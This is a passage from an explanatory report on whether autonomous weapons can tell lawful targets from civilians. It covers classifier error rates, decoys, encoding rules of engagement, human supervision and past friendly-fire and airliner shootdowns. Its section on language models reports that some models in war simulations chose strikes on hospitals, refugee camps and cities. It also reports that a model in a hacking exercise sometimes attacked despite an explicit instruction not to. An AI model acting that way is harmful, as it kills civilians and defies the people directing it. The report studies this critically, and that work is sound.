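The formula works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that 90 per cent of the objects it scores at 0.90 are valid targets, and likewise for every other score. Testers check this by grouping objects by score and counting the valid targets in each group. Many classifiers fail the check because their training rewards putting objects in the right class more than estimating uncertainty accurately. A classifier can score most military trucks above most tractors and still give every vehicle too high a score.

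A well-calibrated drone can lose its calibration when it moves to a place with a different mix of vehicles. Suppose the contractor calibrated the road drone on a range where half the vehicles were military. Among those that scored 0.90, there were nine military vehicles for each civilian one. During the curfew, nine in ten vehicles on the real road are military. This multiplies the odds by nine, to 81 to 1, so a vehicle that scores 0.90 is almost 99 per cent certain to be military. When the authorities lift the curfew for the evacuation, only one vehicle in twenty is military. The odds fall to 9 to 19, and a vehicle with the same score has a 32 per cent probability of being military.

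The force would have to raise the threshold to about 0.995 to keep the real probability above 0.91 during the evacuation. That is easy if somebody knows the traffic has changed and can still contact the drone. The calculation also assumes that the vehicles look much as they did on the range. If they don't, nobody knows what real probability a score of 0.90 corresponds to until someone has collected new pictures and established what each vehicle really was.

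### Measured error rates from the air

Published tests suggest that 95 per cent is optimistic for a cheap drone. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a small, fast detector on 1,700 drone photographs with seven classes of target, including soldiers, tanks and radars. They used image filters to make grey, thermal, night-vision, and lightly fogged and blurred versions of the photographs, and trained and tested the detector on each. In the first three versions, 71 to 75 per cent of its detections were right, and it found 62 to 67 per cent of the objects present. In light fog and blur, 62 per cent of its detections were right, and it found 56 per cent of the objects.

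These figures don't measure civilian deaths, because a wrong detection could be a tank that the software labelled as artillery, and the dataset has no separate class for civilians. The results also depend on the choice of measure. On Shuvo and colleagues' main score, which averages performance over many thresholds, the foggy pictures came second of the four.

The Dutch research organisation TNO and several arms companies ran a harder test, reported in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026). They tried eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. Nobody had published the footage, so the models could not have trained on it. The models only had to find each object and classify it as a person or a vehicle. The best model reached an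 average precision of 29.3 per cent. (Average precision combines how many objects the software finds with how many of its detections are right, and a perfect detector would score 100.) For small objects seen from the air, no model scored above 10 per cent on a stricter version of the measure.

Part of this poor result comes from the scoring. A model could lose points for drawing its box around a tank but leaving out the gun barrel, which hardly matters in practice. The models had also been trained on civilian pictures, and an army that used its own pictures would presumably do better. But when Liezenga and colleagues trained the models further on drone pictures of Chinese cities, the models improved on views from the air and got worse on views from the ground. Since the test put tanks and family cars in one class called "vehicle", even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could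 tell them apart.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether a general-purpose model with no special training could tell military vehicles apart. They used 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model correctly identified 81 per cent of the vehicles in one video, 88 per cent in another and 45 per cent in the third. They attributed the difference to video quality. An army that had tested the model only on the first two videos would not have known that its accuracy could fall to 45 per cent.

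### Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception

Errors tend to cluster in particular conditions, such as smoke, snow or branches in front of the target. Alblas and colleagues tried to find these clusters automatically with a second AI model that groups test pictures by their surroundings and describes each group. The model identified blur and other disturbances that the researchers had added to photographs of dogs. For military vehicles, its descriptions of the groups overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the method can't yet replace a person reviewing the errors.

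In war, the enemy also creates unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In July 2026 Russian military trucks near the front had zebra stripes. Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) quotes the lab's Todd Humphreys explaining that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so software may not recognise them. The experts cited in Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* expect any such pattern to work only briefly.

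A missed truck harms no civilian directly, but the other army's response might. If it lowers the threshold until the drones attack striped trucks again, they would also attack more tractors. Retraining the classifier on striped trucks is better, but if the classifier learns to treat stripes as a sign of a military vehicle, the drones could attack a farmer who has a striped tarpaulin.

Decoys exploit false positives. Forces News' *The art of deception* describes a Russian video of a drone homing in on what looked like a Ukrainian rocket launcher but was an inflatable. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports mannequins in Russian trenches. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that medium-quality decoys are good enough if troops support them with other deception, partly because weapons with automatic recognition are spreading.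 Decoys can also fool human pilots, but a pilot who has hit one inflatable may look harder at the next, while a robot with an unchanged classifier will attack that one too.

A decoy next to a village draws attacks towards the houses, so decoys are safer for civilians when they are placed in empty fields. The ICRC lists deception, hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons why autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

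### Status that no image shows

Better cameras and more training data could prevent many of these mistakes, but would not help when a lawful target and a protected person look the same.

Suppose that 20 fighters and 30 farmers in a district carry rifles, the farmers to protect themselves against wolves and thieves. A drone that attacks anyone with a rifle, and never mistakes anything else for one, would attack all 50 people. Its engineers could report that it recognises rifles perfectly, but 60 per cent of the people it attacked would be civilians. To attack fewer civilians, the software would also have to distinguish people who carry rifles to fight from those who carry them for protection.

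A medic in uniform looks like any other soldier except for an armband that may be only a few pixels wide. A wounded soldier may lie still, as a healthy one does when hiding, or gesture incoherently from pain. Countries disagree even on what a white flag means, according to the ICRC. Belgium and France take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate.

Context can also mislead a robot. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the example of a person receiving help from the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières. This is no evidence that the person is a civilian, because the organisation helps fighters as well. The paper also argues that a drone that normally combines its own recognition with input from an operator and outside intelligence may have to abandon its mission if it loses contact, because its camera alone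 might not justify an attack. Armies have an incentive to let the drone continue, since a main reason for making drones autonomous is that jamming can cut off contact.

For objects, the facts that can't be seen are usually how they are used or what the enemy plans to do with them. A bridge may become a military objective because enemy forces are about to cross it. People can also misjudge an object's use. On 28 February 2026, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 156 people. According to Moffett, an American inquiry found that targeting data still listed the school as part of the military compound next door, although the two had been separate for years. Officials blamed the outdated data, not the technology. An autonomous weapon with the same data would have had no better way to find out that the school was separate from the compound.

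One proposed remedy is a second profile of things the weapon must spare, such as ambulances. This would probably save some lives, but Article 36 objects that it reverses the legal presumption that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. A list of protected shapes makes civilians responsible for being recognizable. A van in which a family takes a wounded relative to hospital would not be on the list. An enemy that learned a red cross stops an attack would also have a reason to paint one on its trucks.

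### People beside the target

A drone can also classify its target correctly and still kill civilians nearby. A warhead that kills everyone within 10 metres covers about 314 square metres. On a farm road at night, that area might contain only the truck's crew. In a market with one person to every five square metres, it would contain about 60 people, yet both strikes would count as successes in tests of the classifier.

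A target such as an ammunition truck or a propane tank may explode far more violently than the drone that hits it. The ICRC says attackers must also consider indirect harm they could reasonably foresee, wherever and whenever it occurs. That is hard to do when they don't yet know when or where the strike will happen.

Engineers could program the drone to hold fire if it detects a person within 30 metres of the truck. But people look small from a height, and every model that Liezenga and colleagues tested did worst on small objects seen from the air. The models did best with people who filled a large part of the picture, which for a diving drone happens only in the last moments before impact. People indoors or under a canvas roof would not appear in the picture. Whether software can weigh harm to civilians against the military advantage, as proportionality requires, is a harder problem.

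The threshold for this rule should also be low, because overlooking a bystander is worse than calling off an attack needlessly. If the drone breaks off whenever there is a 5 per cent chance that a shape is a bystander, it will spare more civilians, but it will abandon many attacks because a bush or fence post might be a person.

### Attacking objects and attacking people

Nearly all these problems are smaller if the weapon attacks only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. These remain military targets, and few civilian objects have a similar sensor signature. The ICRC points out that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon tuned to a type of enemy submarine. It wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that attack people and limit all others to targets that are military by nature.

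The case against weapons that attack people is weaker where there are few or no civilians. If 900 of the 1,000 people in an area are fighters, the classifier from the village example would direct only 0.6 per cent of its attacks at civilians. Article 36, which also wants a ban, accepts that existing law might permit such a weapon where a force has effectively excluded civilians. But the calculation leaves out soldiers who are hors de combat, and their number grows during the battle. If the first strikes wound 30 of 100 soldiers, a drone that attacks human shapes may then attack those 30.

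Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) itself stresses that a ban on targeting people, which would restrict weapons to objects, would not be enough. A drone set to attack "any vehicle" could kill a family inside one without having a profile of a person. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if it launches an autonomous weapon against troop carriers where one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it as well. A ban on attacking people would not have covered the propane tanks at Zaporizhzhia, but a limit to objects that are military by nature would have, because a propane tank at a petrol station is an ordinary civilian object.

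## Can rules of engagement and the law of war be written into a robot?

A rule such as "attack only warships" is fairly easy to program, because a warship is nearly always a lawful target whatever its crew is doing. Most orders on the use of force are harder to program because they depend on where the troops are, who has given approval, how the people in front of them are behaving and what else a shot might hit. Software can check the location and the approval, but nobody has shown that it can reliably judge what a person intends or whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

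### What the rules contain

Armed forces keep most of their rules of engagement secret. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), written for training and exercises, contains a list of sample rules that any country can use. The drafter of a mission's rules chooses from the list and fills in the blanks. One sample rule permits attacks on hostile forces within an area that the drafter names. Another requires troops to identify a target by eye and by some number of other means, such as thermal imaging or intercepted signals.

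Troops may attack someone because of either that person's status or their conduct. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter from an American military law handbook, explains that once a senior authority has declared a force hostile, US troops may attack its members whatever they are doing, unless they are surrendering or hors de combat. Anybody else becomes a target only by committing a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or showing hostile intent (the threat of imminent force). Using or threatening force to obstruct the troops' mission also counts.

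The rules for a mission can never take away an American commander's right and duty to defend their unit, but some other countries let higher authorities limit self-defence. Some rules apply only after a named commander activates them. Commanders may tighten the rules that come from above but not loosen them.

| Part of the rules | What a machine can check | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
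| Area and time | Position and clock, if the satellite signal is genuine | Whether the limits still make sense |
| Approval | An electronically signed message | Whether the commander understood the situation |
| Identification | Whether two sensors agree | Whether both made the same mistake |
| Status | Vehicle types, some uniforms, identification signals | Fighters without uniforms; surrender and wounds |
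| Conduct | Gunfire, aim, distance, speed | What the person means to do |
| Harm to civilians | Detected people within the blast radius | People out of sight; what the target is worth |

The default, meaning what a robot may do when no rule applies, matters as much as the rules. Under Cole and colleagues' Sanremo scheme, troops may do only what the rules authorise, apart from self-defence. Under the American rules, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic unless a further measure restricts it. So if a programmer forgot to enter a restriction, a robot with the American default might attack where one with the Sanremo default would hold fire.

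Cole and colleagues also include a targeting checklist that resembles a computer program. It has eleven steps, nearly all yes-or-no questions followed by an instruction to go on or not to attack. A computer can answer the second question, whether the target is on a no-strike list, by looking it up. The fourth asks whether destroying the target would bring a definite military advantage in the current circumstances, and the tenth whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Writing "if yes, do not attack" after the tenth question takes one line of code, but something still has to compute the answer. Lawyers already find it hard to turn the law into rules for people. Carswell, in *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations*, warns that the law does not translate easily into rules of engagement.

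### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to compute some of these answers. In 2009 he and two colleagues described an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that controls the robot and the robot's weapons. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

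1. It turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. If even one applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.
3. It checks a list of obligations. Unless at least one calls for the attack, it blocks the attack here too.
4. It takes the most effective weapon, tries different release points, discards any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm.
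5. It compares that harm with the limit for a target of this importance. If the harm is too high, it tries a less effective weapon, and if none is left, it holds fire.

If $F_1$ to $F_m$ are the prohibitions and $O_1$ to $O_n$ the obligations, an attack gets past the third step only if

$$\neg(F_1 \lor \dots \lor F_m) \;\land\; (O_1 \lor \dots \lor O_n)$$

This is a simple use of deontic logic, the logic of prohibitions, obligations and permissions. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin described it as comparatively transparent. This transparency is an advantage over a trained classifier because an investigator can read which rule blocked or allowed an attack.

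The researchers demonstrated the governor in a simulator, with an uncrewed aircraft whose control software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral. They were inside the permitted zone, but the cemetery counted as cultural property, so a prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack. In another, a small enemy convoy, which the aircraft was obligated to attack, stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, though the bomb might kill whoever was in the taxi.

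The logic worked, but the simulator removed most of the difficulty of such decisions by giving the governor the enemy's identity and the cemetery's location. Arkin called accurate target identification a major assumption of the research and expected it to become possible eventually. The figures for each weapon's damage were hypothetical.

A table set how much civilian harm a target could justify. It graded military necessity from 1 to 5 and civilian harm from none to high. The convoy had a necessity grade of 2, which allowed low harm. With a grade of 1, the governor would have had to spare the taxi or hold fire, while a grade of 5 would have allowed high harm. The judgement about proportionality was therefore made before the flight, by the people who wrote the table and entered the convoy's grade.

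Turning rules of engagement into obligations removes discretion that soldiers have. The Sanremo rules mostly permit or forbid actions, so a soldier who may attack a convoy may also let it pass because something about it looks wrong. The governor is cautious in that it blocks any attack that no obligation calls for, but once somebody has entered "enemy convoys must be engaged", the robot can't let a convoy pass for that reason.

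The prohibitions also protect only what someone has entered into the system. If a clinic opened last week and isn't on the map, the governor can't keep a bomb away from it. Arkin's design included safeguards such as two-key permission for changes to the stored law of war and an override, described in Communications of the ACM, but neither would help unless someone knew about the clinic.

A recent system applies the idea to software that plans rather than shoots. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built a monitor for language models that arrange tasks such as medical evacuations. It checks places, timing and the wording of documents together, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to a violation. In their example, an aircraft receives protective medical markings and then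 somebody adds ammunition to its cargo list. In simulation, the full monitor stopped every attack on the software with no false alarms. It could block the ammunition flight but could not determine whether it was perfidy, the crime of abusing protected status to deceive an enemy, because that depends on intent.

### One rule, word by word

Suppose a commander gives the order "engage armed persons showing hostile intent" to a ground robot that guards a checkpoint. At dusk a man with a long object walks towards it. A programmer might have written the order like this:

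$$\text{attack if: armed} \land \neg\,\text{friendly} \land \big(\text{aiming} \lor (\text{within 50 m} \land \text{ignored a warning})\big)$$

| Word in the order | What the robot can sense | What it must infer or weigh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Armed" | The object's length, shape and heat | Whether it is a rifle, and why he carries it |
| "Hostile" | Which way the object points | Whether he is aiming at the troops, at a stray dog or at nothing |
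| "Intent" | His speed, his path, his response to a loudspeaker | Whether he understood the warning and what he will do next |
| "Engage" | Other people in view, and which weapons it has | Whether a warning shot would do, and whom a bullet might hit behind him |

The formula's conditions are reasonable. Aiming a weapon, coming within range and failing to respond to warnings are all on Cole and colleagues' list of possible signs of hostile intent. But they add that no checklist can settle whether someone has hostile intent, and the formula is a checklist. A robot following it would kill a deaf shepherd carrying his rifle home. It would also ignore a man on a rooftop reading the checkpoint's coordinates into a phone, though passing on targeting information is on the same list.

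The order gives no basis for the 50 metres or for a time limit, so an engineer who needs a number has to invent one. Under the American rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and troops are supposed to consider all the facts known to them at the time.

The word "engage" also loses meaning when applied to a robot. Troops who use force in self-defence should start with the least harmful option that would work. Cole and colleagues list these options, from presence through spoken warnings and physical pressure to firearms. A robot that has only a loudspeaker and a machine gun has no option between a spoken warning and gunfire.

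Then there is the way such a program handles doubt. Suppose it treats a statement as true once it is 90 per cent certain, and an attack depends on four uncertain statements: the object is a rifle, the man isn't friendly, he heard the warning, and he understood it. If the errors are independent, the probability that all four are true may be only

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

The robot would have to be about 97.4 per cent certain of each to be 90 per cent certain of all four, and all four could still be true of a man who is merely stubborn. If the errors aren't independent, the probability that all four are true could be as low as 60 per cent.

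The order's legal basis is also unclear, because the robot could be defending the people at the checkpoint or attacking an enemy fighter. According to the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), the American rules apply one standard to everyone targeted for their conduct, and this has led many soldiers to mistake self-defence for the legal basis of such attacks. Proportionality in self-defence means using no more force than is needed to stop the threat, while proportionality in an attack compares civilian harm with military advantage. Cole and colleagues warn against confusing the two, and a robot would need a separate calculation for each.

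People also get this rule wrong. GPPi (2017), a Berlin think tank, quotes an investigator who called the way US troops used self-defence and hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties from 2011 to 2012. PHAP, an association of humanitarian workers, hosted a briefing on this problem by Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School. According to the summary, clearer rules and better practice could protect civilians without getting more soldiers killed. Clearer rules would also help a programmer, but a faithful translation of the present rule would include the vagueness that has already led to deaths.

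### The case for human judgement

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and one of the earliest critics of these weapons, argued that software cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, as the law of war requires, because nobody can give it a usable definition of a civilian. The 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims defines civilians only as people who are not members of the armed forces. People use common sense to apply that definition, and Sharkey saw no prospect of programming common sense into a robot.

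Human Rights Watch made the same point in 2012 with the example of a mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier can recognise a frightened parent and children playing, but a robot might register a person running towards it and two armed people. Better recognition of toy guns would solve this case, but the soldier understands the scene without having trained on it.

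Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem, choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm to civilians, and a hard one, deciding whether the target is worth that harm at all. Arkin's governor searches for an answer to the easy problem but reads the answer to the hard one from a table. Human Rights Watch added that the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided in the circumstances, and that nobody can program an answer for every circumstance in advance.

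Armies set thresholds for expected civilian deaths. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike expected to kill 35 civilians could need approval from as high as the US Secretary of Defense. A machine could easily apply that threshold, but the threshold only determined who had to make the decision. A strike expected to kill 34 civilians was not lawful just because it fell below the threshold, and somebody still had to judge what it would achieve.

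SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, reports that states seem to agree that the law of war lets people use autonomous functions to help carry out their legal duties, but only to a limited extent. Participants in its workshop gave four reasons for a limit. Like Sharkey, they argued that some judgements depend on context and cannot be turned into technical indicators. They also argued that the law addresses some of its rules to people, that machines cannot take over accountability, and that unlimited reliance on autonomous functions would breach the Martens Clause, which applies the principles of humanity to cases that treaties do not cover.

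Better software could weaken Sharkey's argument but not the other three, which would apply even to a machine that judged every case correctly. Sharkey's practical objection is strong enough on its own against today's weapons, because no public test has shown a robot reliably recognising hostile intent or excessive harm outside a simulator that supplied the hard facts.

### Holding fire and narrowing the task

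One approach is to make the rules so conservative that the robot seldom has to judge. The law allows some harm to civilians, but a commander can forbid any attack in which such harm is foreseeable, so the robot does not need a table of how many civilian deaths are acceptable. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) contains ten rules of this kind for a language model that runs a checkpoint. For example, the model should default to defensive monitoring if someone's intent is ambiguous, and should only observe and report if it suspects that noncombatants are present.

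Rules like these would probably spare many people, provided that the robot registers the doubt. If its classifier gives a spade a score of 0.97 as a rifle, the robot registers no doubt and the cautious rule never applies. Another of the ten rules forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, but sensors detect only movement and shape, from which intent must be inferred. Caution also makes the robot less useful. If it only watches whenever civilians may be near, it can do little in a town, and a commander under pressure can relax the setting so that it does more. A robot that guards other people may also let them die by holding fire, for example if the man at the checkpoint does have a bomb.

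Arkin argues that a robot can wait before firing because it need not protect itself. This is the best of the replies for the checkpoint. GPPi quotes a British soldier who thought that a very narrow right of self-defence would mean a much higher risk of "guys going home in bodybags". If the robot stands alone, waiting for the man to shoot first risks only a machine. Rules of engagement already cover this choice. Under Cole and colleagues' menu, a force can forbid violence in defence of its own property, permit non-deadly violence, or permit killing. An army could treat its robots as property and forbid violence in their defence.

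But waiting endangers any soldiers behind the robot, and the American right of self-defence covers other US forces nearby. The enemy could also exploit the restraint by walking up to the robot and switching it off. An attack drone with ten minutes of battery left can't wait long for better evidence. The argument for restraint also applies only to self-defence. A robot that attacks members of a declared hostile force because of their status isn't defending itself, so this restraint doesn't protect a farmer whom it mistakes for one of them.

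A third possibility is to use the robot only where simple rules are enough. This has worked for a long time. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces American weapons with autonomous functions back to the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo of the Second World War that steered by underwater sound. The torpedo could not judge anything, but almost nobody except the enemy was using submarines there, and the aircraft's crew had to make sure that none of their own submarines were near.

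The limit works only while the facts behind it hold, and the robot usually can't tell when they change, as when the authorities lift a curfew and the road fills with evacuees. So people have to choose the setting and keep checking it. Several proposals use rules of engagement this way, to limit the people who send the robot. CISAC's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* suggests regulating military AI through them. Deveraux (2026), who sees the use of autonomous weapons as a gap in American policy, wants requirements for certification, authority, restrictions and accountability, with humans shaping the limits of each mission. This approach is much more feasible than programming a robot to recognise hostile intent, but it rules out many of the jobs armies want autonomous weapons to do, such as fighting in towns.

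### Giving the rules to a language model

Language models seem to offer a way around the translation problem because they can apply terms like "hostile intent" or "excessive", as written, to a description of the situation. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, they often did this well, but not reliably.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios taken from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Each model had to recommend a course of action in scenarios that contained legal problems such as human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for marking the answers. The compliance score in the table shows how often the recommendation respected a legal constraint when one applied.

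| Model | Refused to answer | Named the constraint | Complied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.1% | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 28.7% | 35.0% |
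| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

Even the best model broke the law on 8 per cent of these occasions. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. The large commercial models mostly made mistakes in close cases, for example by misjudging proportionality when several aims competed. The small models often approved direct strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them.

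The small models matter most for a robot that must work without a communications link, because they can run on modest hardware. To fit a model into less memory, engineers often store its numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this to the three small models, compliance fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent. Running on a powerful gaming laptop, the models still took 17 to 20 seconds on average to reach a decision.

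Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mainly because they fail to identify the constraints that apply. Their evidence is that the models that named more constraints also complied more, but this is weak support because larger models are better at nearly everything. The judges that applied the experts' checklists, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested, and they ranked first, second and fourth. The gap between large and small models is too wide to be explained by judges favoring their own answers, but the order near the top may be unreliable.

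The models' refusals were a poor indicator of how well they understood the law. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, and no model refused scenarios set in the former Soviet region, though the violence and legal problems were similar.

Openly illegal requests are easier for a model to recognise. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test of eight models with 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the law of war, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. It reports that most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and that GPT-4o refused over 98 per cent.

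Drinkall tested three models, including GPT-4o, by running 30 simulations of a crisis with each. In every simulation, a single model controlled six imaginary countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy and strikes on military targets, but also strikes on a hospital, a refugee camp and a residential city.

| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
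| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one sixth | 0.90 |

Each simulation allows at most 252 actions, with six countries taking up to three on each of 14 turns, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of the possible actions. Still, the same product that refused nearly every openly illegal request attacked civilians in a third of the simulated wars. Drinkall's estimate of civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose as the crises went on, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

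Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged violence, and there is no comparison with human players. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, so the rates are little evidence of how the best models of December 2026 would behave. But the difference between refusing a request and behaving well through a long task still exists in newer models, as Mythos 5 showed in the UK AISI hacking exercise.

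Neither Drinkall nor Li and colleagues compared models that had written rules of engagement with models that had none. The closest comparison is the replay of the hacking exercise, where an explicit instruction not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in most runs but not all. Written rules might work about as well for weapons, though the exercise involved no weapons. Li and colleagues also found that models made fewer violations when they reasoned step by step before answering, which is easy to require at a headquarters but delays a drone's response.

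Developers can add a second language model to check the first one against the rules, as the checkpoint framework does. If the two models are different enough, the second may catch violations that the first missed. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) warns that when AI agents oversee other agents that combine battlefield intelligence, the people in charge supervise the overseeing agents instead of the judgements that determine what happens on the battlefield.

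## How far does human command reduce the risk?

People can affect what an autonomous weapon does at four points, but each reduces the risk only under certain conditions. They choose the mission and its limits before launch. Depending on the weapon, they may also approve each target, watch the weapon while it works, or abort an attack that has begun.

| What the person does | Information | Time | Link to the weapon | Authority to refuse |
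| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses the mission and limits | Who and what will be in the area, and how the weapon behaves there | Hours or days | None needed | Can decline to use the weapon |
| Approves a target | Evidence that the software hasn't already used | Minutes, or longer for a building | Both ways, if the weapon is in flight | Can reject a target without having to prove it is civilian |
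| Watches | Live pictures, and what the software is about to attack | Hours of steady attention | From the weapon | Can step in on a suspicion |
| Aborts | A sign that something is wrong | Seconds | To the weapon, in spite of jamming | Can abort without asking anyone |

In the village of 1,000 people from the earlier example, the classifier marked 19 fighters and 49 civilians. Suppose a reviewer must approve each attack and never rejects a real fighter. The number of civilians attacked then depends on how many of the classifier's mistakes the reviewer catches.

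| Mistaken targets the reviewer rejects | Civilians attacked | Share of attacks on civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49 | 72% |
| Half | 24 or 25 | 56% |
| 90% | 5 | 21% |
| 98% | 1 | 5% |

All four reviewers are "in the loop", but one of them prevents no deaths. A reviewer who sees only the frame in which a spade resembles a rifle will probably make the same mistake as the software. Seeing the scene from another angle, or calling somebody who knows the village, would help more than having a second person look at the same image.

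A more accurate weapon is harder to supervise because its supervisor sees fewer mistakes. On the road during the curfew, only about one attack in 170 would be wrong, and a supervisor who has watched 169 correct attacks is unlikely to be fully alert for the next.

Whether an operator can abort an attack depends mostly on how much time is left. A drone that dives from 300 metres away at 50 metres a second reaches its target in six seconds. If the video takes half a second to arrive, the operator needs four seconds to see the problem and react, and the abort command takes another half second, the operator has one second to spare, which is too little time to ask a superior first.

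### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport used by both military and civilian aircraft. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and shows them to the crew, and its recordings were largely correct. The Airbus was at about 12,000 feet and climbing, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, below 8,000 feet and descending towards the ship.

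The US Navy's inquiry traced the mistaken "F-14" identification to a military transponder signal that a crew member had associated with the Airbus. The signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, where the operator had left the equipment pointed. After somebody called out "F-14", others interpreted what they saw to fit that identification, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from small numerical displays and work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

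The crew had some chances to correct the mistake. Someone checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. The ship sent radio warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

Rogers had the authority to hold fire, and the weapon would not launch without his order. According to the inquiry, he had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to shoot, during a surface battle and with a crew to protect. He did not have an accurate account of what the computer had recorded. A simple program that fired only on descending aircraft would have spared the Airbus, though it might have made other mistakes, such as ignoring a fighter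 that attacked in level flight.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The Patriot is an air defence missile system that can fire automatically or wait for its crew's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery destroyed an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

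In these accidents, the computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. They write that an error in an automated aid set off the cascade, and that a practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it easier.

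According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident report, the Kuwait crew thought a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had little information with which to question the system's classification. The profile for anti-radiation missiles was broad enough for a descending jet to fit it, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery did not yet have its full communications equipment, so the crew could not easily check with others. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and had covered little about false alarms.

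False alarms were also likely because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. A Pentagon advisory panel later counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas the Patriots defended. If one flight in 10,000 had looked like a missile, there would have been about four false alarms and nine real ones. In training, nearly everything labeled a missile is one, so crews learn to trust the label more than they should in war.

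The second accident shows that an order can cause an attack even if it isn't an order to fire. According to the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, the launchers were on standby as a precaution after the loss of the Tornado. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the battery to ready its launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired.

Operators could have saved the Airbus by trusting the computer and the Tornado by doubting it. To know whether to trust the computer, an operator needs some evidence from outside the system, such as a timetable or a working radio.

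### An experiment on following a machine's advice

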